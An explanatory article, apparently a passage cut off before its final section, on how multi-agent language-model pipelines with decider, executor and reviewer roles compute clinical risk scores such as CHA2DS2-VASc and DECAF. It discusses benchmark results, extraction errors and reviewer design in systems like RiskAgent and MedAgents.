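# Decider, executor and reviewer agents in medical decisions: how the pipelines work and whether review makes them more reliable

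## Medical decisions split among several language-model agents

Some medical AI systems split a clinical judgement among several language-model agents instead of giving the whole question to one model. One agent reasons about the case, another carries out the steps the first decides on, and a reviewer agent checks the work before anyone acts on it.

Suppose a 58-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. He doesn't have high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure or vascular disease. According to a clinic letter from three years ago, his left arm went weak one morning and recovered within half an hour. His doctor wants to know his risk of stroke. In a three-agent system, a decider picks a suitable scoring rule, here CHA2DS2-VASc, which gives points for age, sex and past illness. An executor searches the record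 for those items and calculates the score. The decider then interprets the result, and the executor puts the answer into the required format. Finally, a reviewer checks the whole sequence and either accepts it or sends it back.

The weak arm described in the old letter recovered so quickly that it suggests a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, which adds two points to the score. The correct total is therefore 2, and guidelines generally recommend an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, at that score. If the executor overlooks the attack, it calculates a score of 0, at which guidelines generally don't recommend the drug, and the answer will be wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

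A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Its input, called the prompt, contains instructions, the patient's record and the question. An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, which are outside programs it can run. One such tool is a clinical calculator, which uses a validated formula or scoring rule to turn patient values into a risk or severity score. A pipeline is a fixed order in which agents pass work to one another. Most medical research on agents now uses designs with several agents. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 and judged that about 82% had fully implemented a multi-agent design.

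One model can fill several agent roles, because a role can be just a paragraph of instructions. For example, one prompt in *Structured Evidence Routing for Incident Risk Prediction from Multimodal Longitudinal EHRs* (2026) first assigns the model the role of reviewer in a system that predicts disease risk. The instructions are to look for unsupported claims and timing errors, and to prefer no change when the assessment is coherent and grounded in evidence. The same model could serve as the predictor if it were given different instructions.

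### The three roles and the case for splitting the work

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and three other universities, introduced the names decider, executor and reviewer in *RiskAgent*. They gave their system a library of 387 clinical calculators, then trained a single small model, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, to perform all three roles.

Actor-critic reinforcement learning, a method of training a program by reward, inspired RiskAgent's design. An actor chooses actions while a critic estimates how much reward they will bring, and the actor shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. RiskAgent follows this method only loosely. A critic in reinforcement learning corrects its estimates against the rewards that follow, but RiskAgent's reviewer, once in use, has only the patient's details and the other agents' work. It receives no information about outcomes, such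 as whether the patient later had a stroke.

Liu and colleagues argue that splitting the work makes each part easier to learn, since choosing the right calculator and reading the right values out of a record are different skills. *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It tested six language models on three scores, including CHA2DS2-VASc, using routine reports on 255 patients at a German heart centre. In the pipeline version, a model only extracted the values and ordinary program code did the arithmetic. Agreement with expert-checked scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.78 for the pipelines and 0.32 for the models working alone. The scores that the treating physicians had written down reached 0.31. But the pipelines also received medical knowledge that experts had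 selected, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to splitting the work, and the comparison does not show what a second agent's opinion would have added.

Splitting a decision among agents also leaves a record that a doctor can check. If the executor's list of values includes "previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack: no", a doctor who remembers the letter can find the mistake in seconds. This is much harder when a model gives a risk estimate in one polished paragraph. In *AeroSpectra Sentinel*, Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) makes a similar case for using an auditable chain of prompts to assess acute asthma, arguing that systems that only classify breathing sounds often lack transparent clinical reasoning and safe rules for escalation.

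The remaining reason for splitting a decision among agents is to have one agent check another's work, as hospital pharmacists already check doctors' prescriptions. But a pharmacist has different training from the doctor and often different information, while a second copy of the same model has neither unless a designer supplies it.

### Simulated specialist panels

An older medical design divides the work by specialty. *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 name the specialties relevant to a multiple-choice question and then write an analysis as a specialist in each. Usually five specialists analysed the question and two analysed the answer options. The model merged their analyses into a report. Each specialist voted on whether to approve it, and those who voted no proposed changes. The model revised the report until every specialist approved it or five attempts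 had passed. It was then prompted to act as the decision maker and choose an answer based on the report.

With GPT-4, the panel averaged 86.7% accuracy across nine sets of medical questions without example questions. The best single-model method without examples averaged 83.0%, and one given examples reached 85.4%. A larger panel was not always more accurate, since in one experiment on US medical licensing exam questions, removing the least relevant specialist raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.2%.

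In *MDAgents*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the panel with the complexity of the case. A moderator agent rates each question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single primary-care agent answers the low-complexity questions, a team of specialists discusses the moderate ones, and a series of teams writes reports that build on each other for the most complex. MDAgents came first on seven of ten benchmarks. The researchers also reran MedAgents, an older system, which scored 79.1% on the licensing questions, compared with 83.9% for a single GPT-4 agent that answered several times and took the most common answer. They used only 50 questions from each benchmark, so the gap amounts to two or three questions.

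Members of a panel all read the same question and give opinions on it, whereas RiskAgent's agents do different jobs, one of which is to run a validated calculator. Liu and colleagues' main criticism of both panel systems is that they rely on medical knowledge the model absorbed in training. The criticism has some force in the case of the man with the weak arm, because five simulated cardiologists could agree on a stroke risk without any of them adding up the score. However, a calculator cannot make up for a value that nobody entered.

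### What reliability means

Evaluations usually emphasise accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Reliability also includes how bad the wrong answers are, whether the system gives the same answer when asked again, how far its stated confidence can be trusted, and whether it identifies the cases it should hand to a person. A doctor deciding whether to depend on a system needs to know all of these.

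Averages hide how severe failures are, so severity should be considered separately. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. In medicine, an agent can cause harm by failing to recommend an action the patient needs (omission) or by recommending a harmful one (commission). Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, illustrate the difference with a simple urinary infection. Failing to recommend a urine test or a first-line antibiotic is an error of omission, while prescribing opioids for the pain or ordering an unnecessary advanced scan is an error of commission.

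To grade such errors, Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions, across 100 consultation cases, from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. Taking no action would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The omission count is somewhat inflated, because actions that an answer implied but didn't state were often counted as missing. *IatroBench* (2026), which also scores the two kinds of harm separately, had similar results. Mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across its six models, while mean commission harm never exceeded 0.61. This makes review harder, because a missing drug, unlike a wrong one, isn't in the answer for the reviewer to notice.

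*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent an agent's results are across reruns. Each task is run several times and scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A patient whose risk is assessed correctly in five runs of ten scores 0, in eight of ten 0.36, and in all ten 1. A patient whose risk is wrong in every run also scores 1, so a consistent agent is not necessarily accurate. Liu and colleagues ran RiskAgent five times and report 78.3% accuracy on questions with verbal answers such as "high risk", with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Overall accuracy was therefore steady, but these figures do not show how many patients received different answers from one run to the next.

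A system can also give different answers when only the description of a case changes. Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases in ways the physicians judged should not affect the recommendations, and every model did worse.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Good calibration is not enough for choosing which patients a doctor should see. A system that gives every answer 78% confidence and is right 78% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish one patient from another. Confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which Rabanser and colleagues measure separately as discrimination. They evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks of general agent tasks and found that recent gains in capability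 had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### Finding out which part helps

When a pipeline beats a single model, the score alone does not show which part is responsible. Researchers usually investigate this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. In Tang and colleagues' ablation of MedAgents on the licensing questions, step-by-step reasoning by one model gave 55% accuracy. Adding the specialists' analyses raised accuracy to 62%, adding the summary report raised it to 65%, and adding the rounds of voting and revision raised it to 67%. Most of the gain therefore came before the specialists reviewed anything. If this experiment used 300 questions, as the main one did, the two-point gain from voting and revision amounts to six questions.

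Even a clean ablation can mislead, because the fuller system usually makes more model calls, and extra attempts can raise accuracy without any discussion or review. An equal-compute comparison removes that advantage by letting the simpler system use as many calls as the larger one. In Kim and colleagues' paper, a single agent with repeated answers used 6.0 calls, their own three-agent system used 9.3, and a five-member MedAgents panel used 20.3. For a fair comparison with that panel, the single agent would answer about twenty times before taking the most common answer.

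However, extra attempts by one model help only up to a point. If the executor overlooked the man's weak arm because the letter never uses the word "stroke", a reviewer running on the same model and reading the same letter may well overlook it for the same reason, while a different model might not. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work. They suggest that the models in mixed teams make partly different errors, which review can catch. Teaming did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. A pipeline diagram looks much the same whether the reviewer adds information or only gives another opinion from the same source, so this has to be checked separately.

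## How the decider and the executor produce an answer

RiskAgent's reviewer comes last and has to catch mistakes made in the four stages before it. Liu and colleagues illustrate those stages with DECAF, a score that estimates the risk of dying in hospital during a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease that narrows the airways. In their example, the calculator returns a score of 4 and a mortality rate of about 31%. They don't describe the patient, so we will suppose she is a 74-year-old woman who has just arrived in hospital with a flare-up, and her doctor wants to know how likely she is to die during this stay.

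DECAF adds up points for five items. *The DECAF Score*, the 2012 study that introduced it, found that these were the strongest predictors of death in such patients. *Validation of the DECAF score to predict hospital mortality in acute exacerbations* (Echevarria, Steer and colleagues, 2016) later tested the score on 1,725 patients in six UK hospitals. The table applies the 2016 paper's scoring rules to the woman's record.

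| Item | Rule | Her record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyspnoea (breathlessness) | 1 point if, on a good day in the past three months, she is too breathless to leave the house without help; 2 if she also needs help with washing and dressing | Goes out only with her son's help; washes and dresses herself | 1 |
| Eosinopenia (few eosinophils, a type of white blood cell) | 1 point if below 0.05 × 10⁹ per litre | 20 cells per microlitre | 1 |
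| Consolidation | 1 point if a chest x-ray shows an area of lung filled with fluid or pus | Present in the right lung | 1 |
| Acidaemia (acidic blood) | 1 point if pH is below 7.30 | pH 7.34 | 0 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1 point if present now or in past episodes | Normal rhythm today; an old letter mentions past episodes | 1 |

Her score is 4. In Echevarria and colleagues' study, 35 of the 113 patients with that score died in hospital, which gives the 31% in the RiskAgent example.

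### Stage 1: choosing a calculator

RiskAgent's 387 calculators come from MDCalc, a website that many doctors use for such scores. A search step first cuts the list to five. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, converts each calculator's name and description into 1,536 numbers. It does the same for the patient's details and the doctor's question, joined into one text. The system then compares the two lists by cosine similarity:

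similarity = (t · p) / (‖t‖ ‖p‖)

The list for the calculator is t, and the list for the patient is p. The dot product t · p multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The length ‖t‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in t. If the lists had only two numbers each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product would be 24, both lengths would be 5, and the similarity would be 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

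The decider receives the five calculators with the highest similarity, picks one and justifies the choice in two or three sentences. It can choose correctly only if the right calculator is among the five, which was true in 99.8% of cases in Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests.

Picking from the five takes clinical judgement, because calculators with similar descriptions can differ greatly in how useful they are for a particular patient. The woman's x-ray suggests pneumonia, so the shortlist might well include CURB-65, a common pneumonia score. Echevarria and colleagues found that, among COPD patients with pneumonia, 7.2% of those CURB-65 rated as low risk died in hospital, compared with 1.6% of those DECAF rated as low risk. They advise against using CURB-65 for these patients. But according to MDCalc's *DECAF Score for Acute Exacerbation of COPD*, DECAF applies only to patients aged 35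 or over who are in hospital mainly because of a COPD flare-up, and not to those with another illness likely to kill them within a year. The decider has to check these conditions because cosine similarity doesn't test them.

The wording of the question also affects the search. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called MedRaC that finds formulas by embedding in much the same way. The right formula was always among its top two results, even when they enlarged the collection from 55 formulas to 785, but the questions named the score to calculate. In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) reran MedRaC on questions that stated only a clinical goal, such as assessing a patient's stroke risk and bleeding risk. Its F1 score, which falls when a system misses a calculator it needs or picks one it doesn't, dropped from 86.6% to about 20%. These cases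 were also harder because each needed several calculators, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the wording. Some of RiskAgent's test questions also name the calculator, such as one asking for a patient's "Risk Score for Asthma Exacerbation". The search would have less to match if a doctor asked only whether the woman is in danger.

### Stage 2: extracting the values and running the calculator

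RiskAgent has a schema for each calculator that lists the required fields and their types, units and permitted values. The executor reads the patient's details and returns a value for every field, using the exact field names. If the output breaks the schema's rules, the system prompts the model to read the details again. The calculator then adds up the points.

The executor can't simply copy three of the woman's five values. The admission note will describe how breathless she is today, but the score uses her breathlessness on a good day in the past three months. Her eosinophil count of 20 is in cells per microlitre, but the threshold of 0.05 is in different units, so an executor that compares them without converting will enter "no" when the answer is "yes". Her heart rhythm is normal today, so the point for atrial fibrillation depends on an old letter. Checking the output against the schema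 can catch an empty field or a misspelt option, but not an incorrect "no" for atrial fibrillation, because "no" is a permitted value.

A missing value is harder to handle because the executor's prompt requires every field and has no instruction for values that the record doesn't contain. For example, a record has no pH value if nobody took the blood sample needed to measure it. In Echevarria and colleagues' study, the researchers gave no point for acidaemia if the patient's oxygen level was above 92% without extra oxygen and the doctor judged the test unnecessary. Six of the 209 patients scored this way died. A specialist might know this convention, but an executor given only the schema has to guess.

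In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) instructed their own agents to answer "N/A" when a required value was missing. A pipeline that allows this will answer fewer questions, but it won't use a guessed value to calculate a validated score.

### Stages 3 and 4: from a score to an answer

The calculator's output goes back to the decider, which interprets it in light of the question. In Liu and colleagues' example, the decider explains that a DECAF score of 4 puts the patient in a high-risk category, with a mortality rate near 31%. The executor then converts this explanation into the required form, which in their tests is one of four answer options. If the options were 5%, 15%, 31% and 50%, it would choose 31%.

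Suppose that in stage 2 the executor overlooks the old letter and enters "no" for atrial fibrillation. The score falls from 4 to 3. In Echevarria and colleagues' study, 15.3% of patients with a score of 3 died (46 of 301), so one wrong value has halved the woman's estimated risk.

If the question asks only for a risk category, however, the same mistake makes no difference, because DECAF scores from 3 to 6 all count as high risk and the woman stays in that group. For a patient whose true score is 3, losing one point would move her to the intermediate group, in which 5.4% of patients died. The effect of an extraction error therefore depends on the question and on how close the patient's score is to a category boundary.

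Even if the pipeline extracts every value correctly, the score gives only a rough estimate of risk. The 31% comes from 113 patients, so its 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 40%. Mortality among high-risk patients also differed between studies, at 21.4% in Echevarria and colleagues' study and 34.7% in the study that introduced the score. A final answer that gives a single percentage leaves out this uncertainty.

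### The MedRisk test

Liu and colleagues tested RiskAgent on MedRisk, a set of 12,352 questions covering 154 diseases. They generated the questions from the calculators. GPT-4o chose random but suitable values for each calculator, and the calculator supplied the correct answer. The researchers removed questions unrelated to risk and added three wrong options to each of the rest. Half the questions have qualitative answers, such as "high risk", and half have quantitative answers, such as "30–37%".

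This design made it possible to test hundreds of calculators without paying doctors to mark thousands of cases. But it also favors RiskAgent, because the correct answer is whatever one of its own calculators returns. The test can't show whether a different calculator would have predicted the patient's outcome better. And since each question began with a calculator's inputs, the test is weak evidence of how RiskAgent would handle real records in which an input is missing or two notes contradict each other.

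Liu and colleagues used 70% of the questions to train their model, 10% to tune it and 20% to test it. They don't report keeping any calculators out of training, so the test mostly measures how well the model handles new patients using calculators it was trained on. The commercial models they compared it with had neither the training nor the calculators. GPT-4o scored 50.68% on the qualitative questions and 38.39% on the quantitative ones, where random guessing would score 25%.

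The ablation gives a better idea of where RiskAgent's advantage comes from. Each cell in the table gives the result for qualitative questions, then for quantitative ones.

| System without a reviewer | Right calculator | Right values | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B alone | – | – | 43.75% / 32.06% |
| With the tool library | 82.06% / 78.49% | 35.06% / 32.71% | 57.95% / 46.59% |
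| With a decider and an executor | 84.50% / 88.15% | 62.17% / 62.91% | 72.00% / 65.58% |

Access to the calculators raised final accuracy by about 14 points on both qualitative and quantitative questions. Splitting the work between a decider and an executor added another 14 points on qualitative questions and 19 on quantitative ones. The choice of calculator was already fairly accurate before the split, so most of the improvement was in extracting the values. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that choosing a tool and filling in its fields are different skills.

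Dividing the roles may not explain all of the improvement, though. The complete RiskAgent used a version of LLaMA-3-8B trained on examples of each stage, while the LLaMA-3-8B tested alone didn't have this training. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues would have had to give the same training to a single agent that did the whole task.

### How a wrong value can lead to a right answer

Before review, the executor extracted the right values for about 62% of the questions. If every answer needed both the right calculator and the right values, and mistakes in the two stages were independent, multiplying the stage accuracies would give a final accuracy of about 53% on qualitative questions and 55% on quantitative ones. Actual final accuracy was higher, at 72.00% and 65.58% respectively.

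The final accuracy is higher than the extraction accuracy because some wrong values still lead to the right option. On the qualitative questions, extraction accuracy was 62.17% and final accuracy was 72%. Even if every question with correct values was answered correctly, the other 9.83 points would have to come from the 37.83% of questions with wrong values, so at least 26% of those were answered correctly. The same calculation gives at least 7% for the quantitative questions.

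Two features of the test make it likely that some errors will still lead to a correct answer. With four options, even a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the executor may find the right option by elimination when an answer matches none of them. The risk categories are also broad, so a small error can leave the category unchanged, as it did when the woman's score fell from 4 to 3. Broad categories would help more on qualitative questions, which is consistent with the higher minimum there, although minimums alone can't establish the cause.

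Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when questions had no answer options. On cases that needed one calculator, their best system extracted the values correctly 53.6% of the time but got 80.2% of the final scores right. Thresholds probably explain part of the gap, because a wrong value can still fall on the correct side of a threshold. If the executor reads the woman's eosinophil count as 30 instead of 20, she still gets the point. Some apparent extraction errors may also come from mistakes in the reference values.

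The pattern reversed when one calculator needed the result of another. In those cases the system extracted 88.5% of values correctly but got only 75.8% of the final scores right. A mistake in the first score carried over into the second, and there were more steps where something could go wrong. Accuracy at the end can't be worked out from accuracy at each stage, so a designer has to measure both.

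When a right answer rests on a wrong value, a reviewer that reports the error has found a real fault, but correcting it doesn't improve the test score. If the reviewer checks only whether the final answer looks plausible, it will miss the error, which could matter for the next question about the same patient.

### MedCalc-Bench and its faulty answers

Liu and colleagues also tested RiskAgent on MedCalc-Bench, an external set of 1,047 patient cases covering 55 calculators, with no answer options to choose from. GPT-4o alone scored 46.13%, and RiskAgent built on GPT-4o scored 67.71%. The version built on the small LLaMA model scored only 27.32%, compared with 16.43% for LLaMA alone. That version had scored over 76% on MedRisk, so its performance there didn't carry over to unfamiliar calculators and questions without options.

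The tools helped most where the main difficulty was the calculation. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 47.50% to 95.00% on drug doses, from 82.50% to 97.08% on physical measurements such as body mass index, and from 32.50% to 52.92% on risk scores. A risk score such as DECAF often requires someone to decide whether a patient's history counts as a particular condition, which a calculator can't do.

All of these figures should be treated with caution, because many of MedCalc-Bench's own answers are wrong. They came from a pipeline much like RiskAgent's, in which GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and code computed the results. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the test answers are likely to be wrong or impossible to calculate from the case. The faults included calculators that didn't suit the patient, misread values, and code that departed from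 the published rules.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times without giving it the original, and accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 cases, chosen because the old and new answers differed most. The physicians agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the original ones 20% of the time, though these cases aren't typical. Still, judging recent models by the original answers lowered their measured accuracy by 16 to 23 points.

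Validated formulas make a pipeline more trustworthy only if they are coded correctly. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, examined the code for all 55 of the benchmark's calculators and found more than 20 errors. In one calculator, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that no patient with liver disease received the points for it.

Krohn-Grimberghe also tested how much of the difficulty came from remembering formulas. When the prompt included the calculator's formula and scoring rules, the accuracy of one mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could run code in both conditions and had no decider, executor or reviewer. This 29.6-point gain is larger than the 21.6 points that RiskAgent added to GPT-4o's accuracy, though the models and benchmark versions differed. Much of RiskAgent's advantage on this test may therefore come from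 supplying the right calculator, which a single model can also use.

### Errors at each step in newer systems

RiskAgent's main results come from LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that reading the record is a weak point.

Wang and colleagues graded the choice of formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. GPT-4o got the final answer right in 62.7% of their cleaned-up MedCalc-Bench cases, but its accuracy fell to 43.6% when every step had to be right. Stricter limits on rounding explain part of the drop, and mistakes by the language model that did the grading may also contribute. That model agreed with experts on 78.3% of its judgements about the extracted values, while two experts agreed with each other on 84.8%.

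Wang and colleagues compared their pipeline, MedRaC, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. MedRaC looks up the formula and has the model write code to do the arithmetic. Formula errors fell from 757 to 170 and arithmetic errors from 426 to 74. Extraction errors fell only from 301 to 237, and errors in interpreting clinical information from 305 to 223. One answer could contain several errors. A pipeline can hand formula lookup and arithmetic to other programs, but the model still has to decide whether "trace ascites" counts as fluid in the abdomen.

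The executor is also more likely to make a mistake when a calculator needs more values. If it reads each value correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five DECAF values right for about 59% of patients. In practice, Zhao and colleagues' system extracted the values correctly in 65.2% of cases for calculators with up to three inputs, 47.5% for those with four to seven, and 36.3% for those with more than seven.

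What the doctor asks also affects where errors occur. When the question named a single calculator, Zhao and colleagues counted no errors in choosing among the shortlisted calculators and 468 wrong values. When a case needed several calculators and the question didn't name them, they counted 460 wrong choices and 116 wrong values. The decider matters more in the second setting, which is closer to a consultation where nobody has yet decided what to calculate.

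*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports 80 extraction errors and 66 tool errors in its best run. In one case the model failed to infer high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Like the letter about the man with the weak arm, the note contained evidence of the condition but didn't name it. In another case the values were right, but the program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone" and matched the wrong drug. RiskAgent avoids some errors of this kind by using existing calculators instead of having a model write them.

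GPT-5.2-Thinking, the strongest model in Krohn-Grimberghe's study, had the formulas, web search and other tools, and solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong. Of the 58 remaining failures, Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 to the model, 19 to faults in the benchmark and 10 to ambiguity. Krohn-Grimberghe assumed, without testing, that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also solve every case that GLM-4.6V had solved, which would put its overall accuracy between 94.7% and 97.4%.

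That leaves few mistakes on short case descriptions with a named calculator. Extraction may be less reliable in a hospital record, where the relevant sentence could be in a letter from three years ago. Zhao and colleagues note that their cases lack the misspellings, odd abbreviations and scanning errors of real records.

### When the format causes the error

An agent can also work out the right answer but fail to write it down correctly. *CureAgent* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) examined 73 multiple-choice questions that TxAgent, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to use biomedical tools, had failed. In 19.2% of the failures, the model didn't produce a final answer that a program could read. In another 12.3%, it ignored the format instructions, for example by writing free text instead of choosing an option. Most of the other failures involved evidence that the model had found but not used properly.

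Xie and Zhang responded by dividing the work between two models. In their system, the "executor" is TxAgent, which gathers evidence with tools. Their "analyst", a Gemini 2.5 model, judges the evidence and so acts as the decider. Ordinary code then converts the analyst's conclusion into the required format, which is the executor's job in RiskAgent.

This system, with one copy of each model, scored 74.7% on a set of treatment questions, compared with 69.3% for TxAgent alone and 63.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Extra attempts probably don't explain the improvement, since TxAgent reached only 73.5% when it answered 30 times and took the most common answer. But the two models had different strengths, so the result doesn't show that giving one model two roles would help as much.

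An answer in the required format can still be wrong. Many calculators accept only certain options, so an executor has to translate the record into one of them. On cases with a single named calculator, Zhao and colleagues counted 386 errors in this translation, nearly as many as the errors from wrong values. In DECAF's breathlessness item, for example, a patient who needs help with washing but not with dressing gets 1 point, because the 2-point option is for patients who need help with both. An executor could read the note correctly and still choose the wrong option.

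Restricting an agent to fixed options can improve one decision and worsen another. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. A summary agent picks out the relevant facts from the record, and a reasoning agent follows four short steps based on treatment guidelines. A fixed-choice agent then selects one of four options: a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot, standard medical treatment, or a conclusion that the patient has not had an ischaemic stroke.

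The complete pipeline improved treatment recommendations for all six models tested on about 1,900 hospital cases and 144 published ones, most of them difficult. With DeepSeek-R1, accuracy across the pooled cases rose from 68.5% to 83.0%. On average across the models, the share of answers that left out important information fell from 38.5% to 24.5%, and the share containing invented information fell from 33.6% to 20.6%.

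Yan and colleagues also estimated how much each part changed accuracy. For treatment, the short reasoning steps raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over a direct answer, the fixed options raised it by 3.8 points over free text, and the summary raised it by 0.6. For identifying the cause of the stroke, the summary raised accuracy by 4.1 points, but fixed options lowered it by 5.1. They conclude that designers should choose the answer format separately for each task.

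One possible reason is that the treatments form a short list, while the cause of a stroke may be unusual or unknown. On the published cases, many of which had unusual causes, the pipeline raised GPT-4o's accuracy on treatment from 65.3% to 75.0% but lowered its accuracy on the cause from 52.1% to 48.6%. The benefit for treatment may also be slightly overstated, because another language model sorted the single models' free-text answers into categories, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have misread some.

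Even the list of treatments has no separate option for patients who receive the clot-dissolving drug and then the procedure, mechanical thrombectomy. Yan and colleagues counted these patients under the procedure, so an agent that chooses "mechanical thrombectomy" for one of them gets full marks. But a doctor can't tell from that answer whether to give the drug first.

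## How the reviewer checks the answer and sends it back

Once the executor has chosen an answer, RiskAgent's reviewer receives one long prompt. It contains the doctor's question, the patient's details, and the input and output of all four stages: choosing a calculator, extracting the values, interpreting the result and selecting the answer. The reviewer must begin its reply with RIGHT or WRONG. If the answer is WRONG, the reviewer also names the faulty stage and describes the error.

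If the executor overlooks the old letter about atrial fibrillation in the earlier example of the woman with COPD, the system puts her risk of dying at about 15% instead of 31%. The letter is part of the input to stage 2, so the reviewer can compare it with the executor's "no" for atrial fibrillation. A good reviewer replies WRONG, names stage 2 and points to the letter. The system then runs stages 2, 3 and 4 again with that comment added. If the executor corrects the value, the answer becomes 31%.

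The prompt tells the reviewer to report only the earliest faulty stage. This saves effort, because the system is about to redo everything after that stage anyway. In pseudocode, the whole loop looks like this:

```
start = 1
comment = none
for attempt = 1 to 3:
    run stages start to 4, using comment
    verdict, stage, reason = reviewer(question, inputs and outputs of stages 1 to 4)
    if verdict is RIGHT:
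        return answer
    start = stage
    comment = reason
return answer        # the reviewer still objects
```

Liu and colleagues allow three attempts but don't say whether the first run counts as one of them. If it does, as in the pseudocode, the system can act on only two objections. Suppose the decider picks the wrong calculator on the first run, and the executor misreads a value on the second and selects the wrong option on the third. The reviewer could catch all three mistakes, but the system would still give a wrong answer because it would have no attempt left to correct the last one.

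The reviewer doesn't have enough information to catch every error. It sees the five shortlisted calculators but not the other 382, so it can't recommend one that the search missed. It also sees a calculator's result but not its code, so it will notice a programming error only if it calculates the score itself.

### Releasing an answer that the reviewer rejects

After the last attempt, RiskAgent releases its latest answer even if the reviewer still objects. Liu and colleagues limit the number of attempts to save computation, and some limit is necessary because the executor and reviewer could otherwise disagree indefinitely. But they don't describe any warning attached to a disputed answer. Without one, a doctor who receives "15%" can't tell whether the reviewer accepted it at once or rejected it three times. The latest answer may also be worse than an earlier, correct one that the reviewer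 rejected by mistake.

Releasing the answer makes sense in a multiple-choice test, where a blank scores no better than a mistake. In a hospital, a wrong answer can be worse than none. Without an answer, a doctor can add up the DECAF score by hand in a couple of minutes, but has little reason to do so after getting an answer of 15% stated with confidence.

Withholding every disputed answer can also block correct ones. Suppose the reviewer still objects to 100 of 1,000 answers after the last attempt, and 40 of those 100 are right. Withholding them all would stop 60 wrong answers and lose 40 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong answers would do and whether anyone else will assess the patients who get no answer. Wu and colleagues found in their consultation cases that doing nothing is not a safe default.

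RiskAgent could avoid much of this dilemma by showing the objection next to the answer, for example "DECAF score 3, but an old letter mentions atrial fibrillation". The reviewer has already written the comment, so showing it would need no further computation, and a doctor could settle the question by reading the letter.

### Training one model to check its own work

Liu and colleagues used a single 8-billion-parameter model for all three roles. They fine-tuned it by low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training examples were of five types, one for each of the four stages and one for review. In a review example, the input is the history of those stages and the target output is a reflection, which is a verdict with an explanation.

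To learn when to object, the model needs training examples that contain errors. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they made these, although the method could make a large difference. The easy way is to change a value in a correct history, say from "yes" to "no", but a reviewer trained on such examples might still miss the errors the executor makes. Alternatively, the researchers could have run the system on training questions and collected its own mistakes. MedRisk would allow this, because every question started from a known calculator and known values. The proportion of correct histories also matters, because a model that sees mostly correct ones can do well in training by nearly always replying RIGHT.

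Length is another constraint. Training examples could have at most 2,560 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1,900 English words. The review prompt is especially long because it repeats the inputs to the earlier stages. The short cases in MedRisk can fit within the limit, but a hospital record with years of letters would not.

Adding the reviewer raised final accuracy by 6 points on qualitative questions and 11 on quantitative ones, but its comments may not explain the whole gain. Liu and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, so it chose its words partly at random. Rerunning it can therefore improve accuracy by chance, even if the comments are useless, as long as the reviewer objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

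### Choices in designing a reviewer

RiskAgent's reviewer reads the full history, runs on the same model as the other agents, and can only send the work back. Other designs differ on each of these points.

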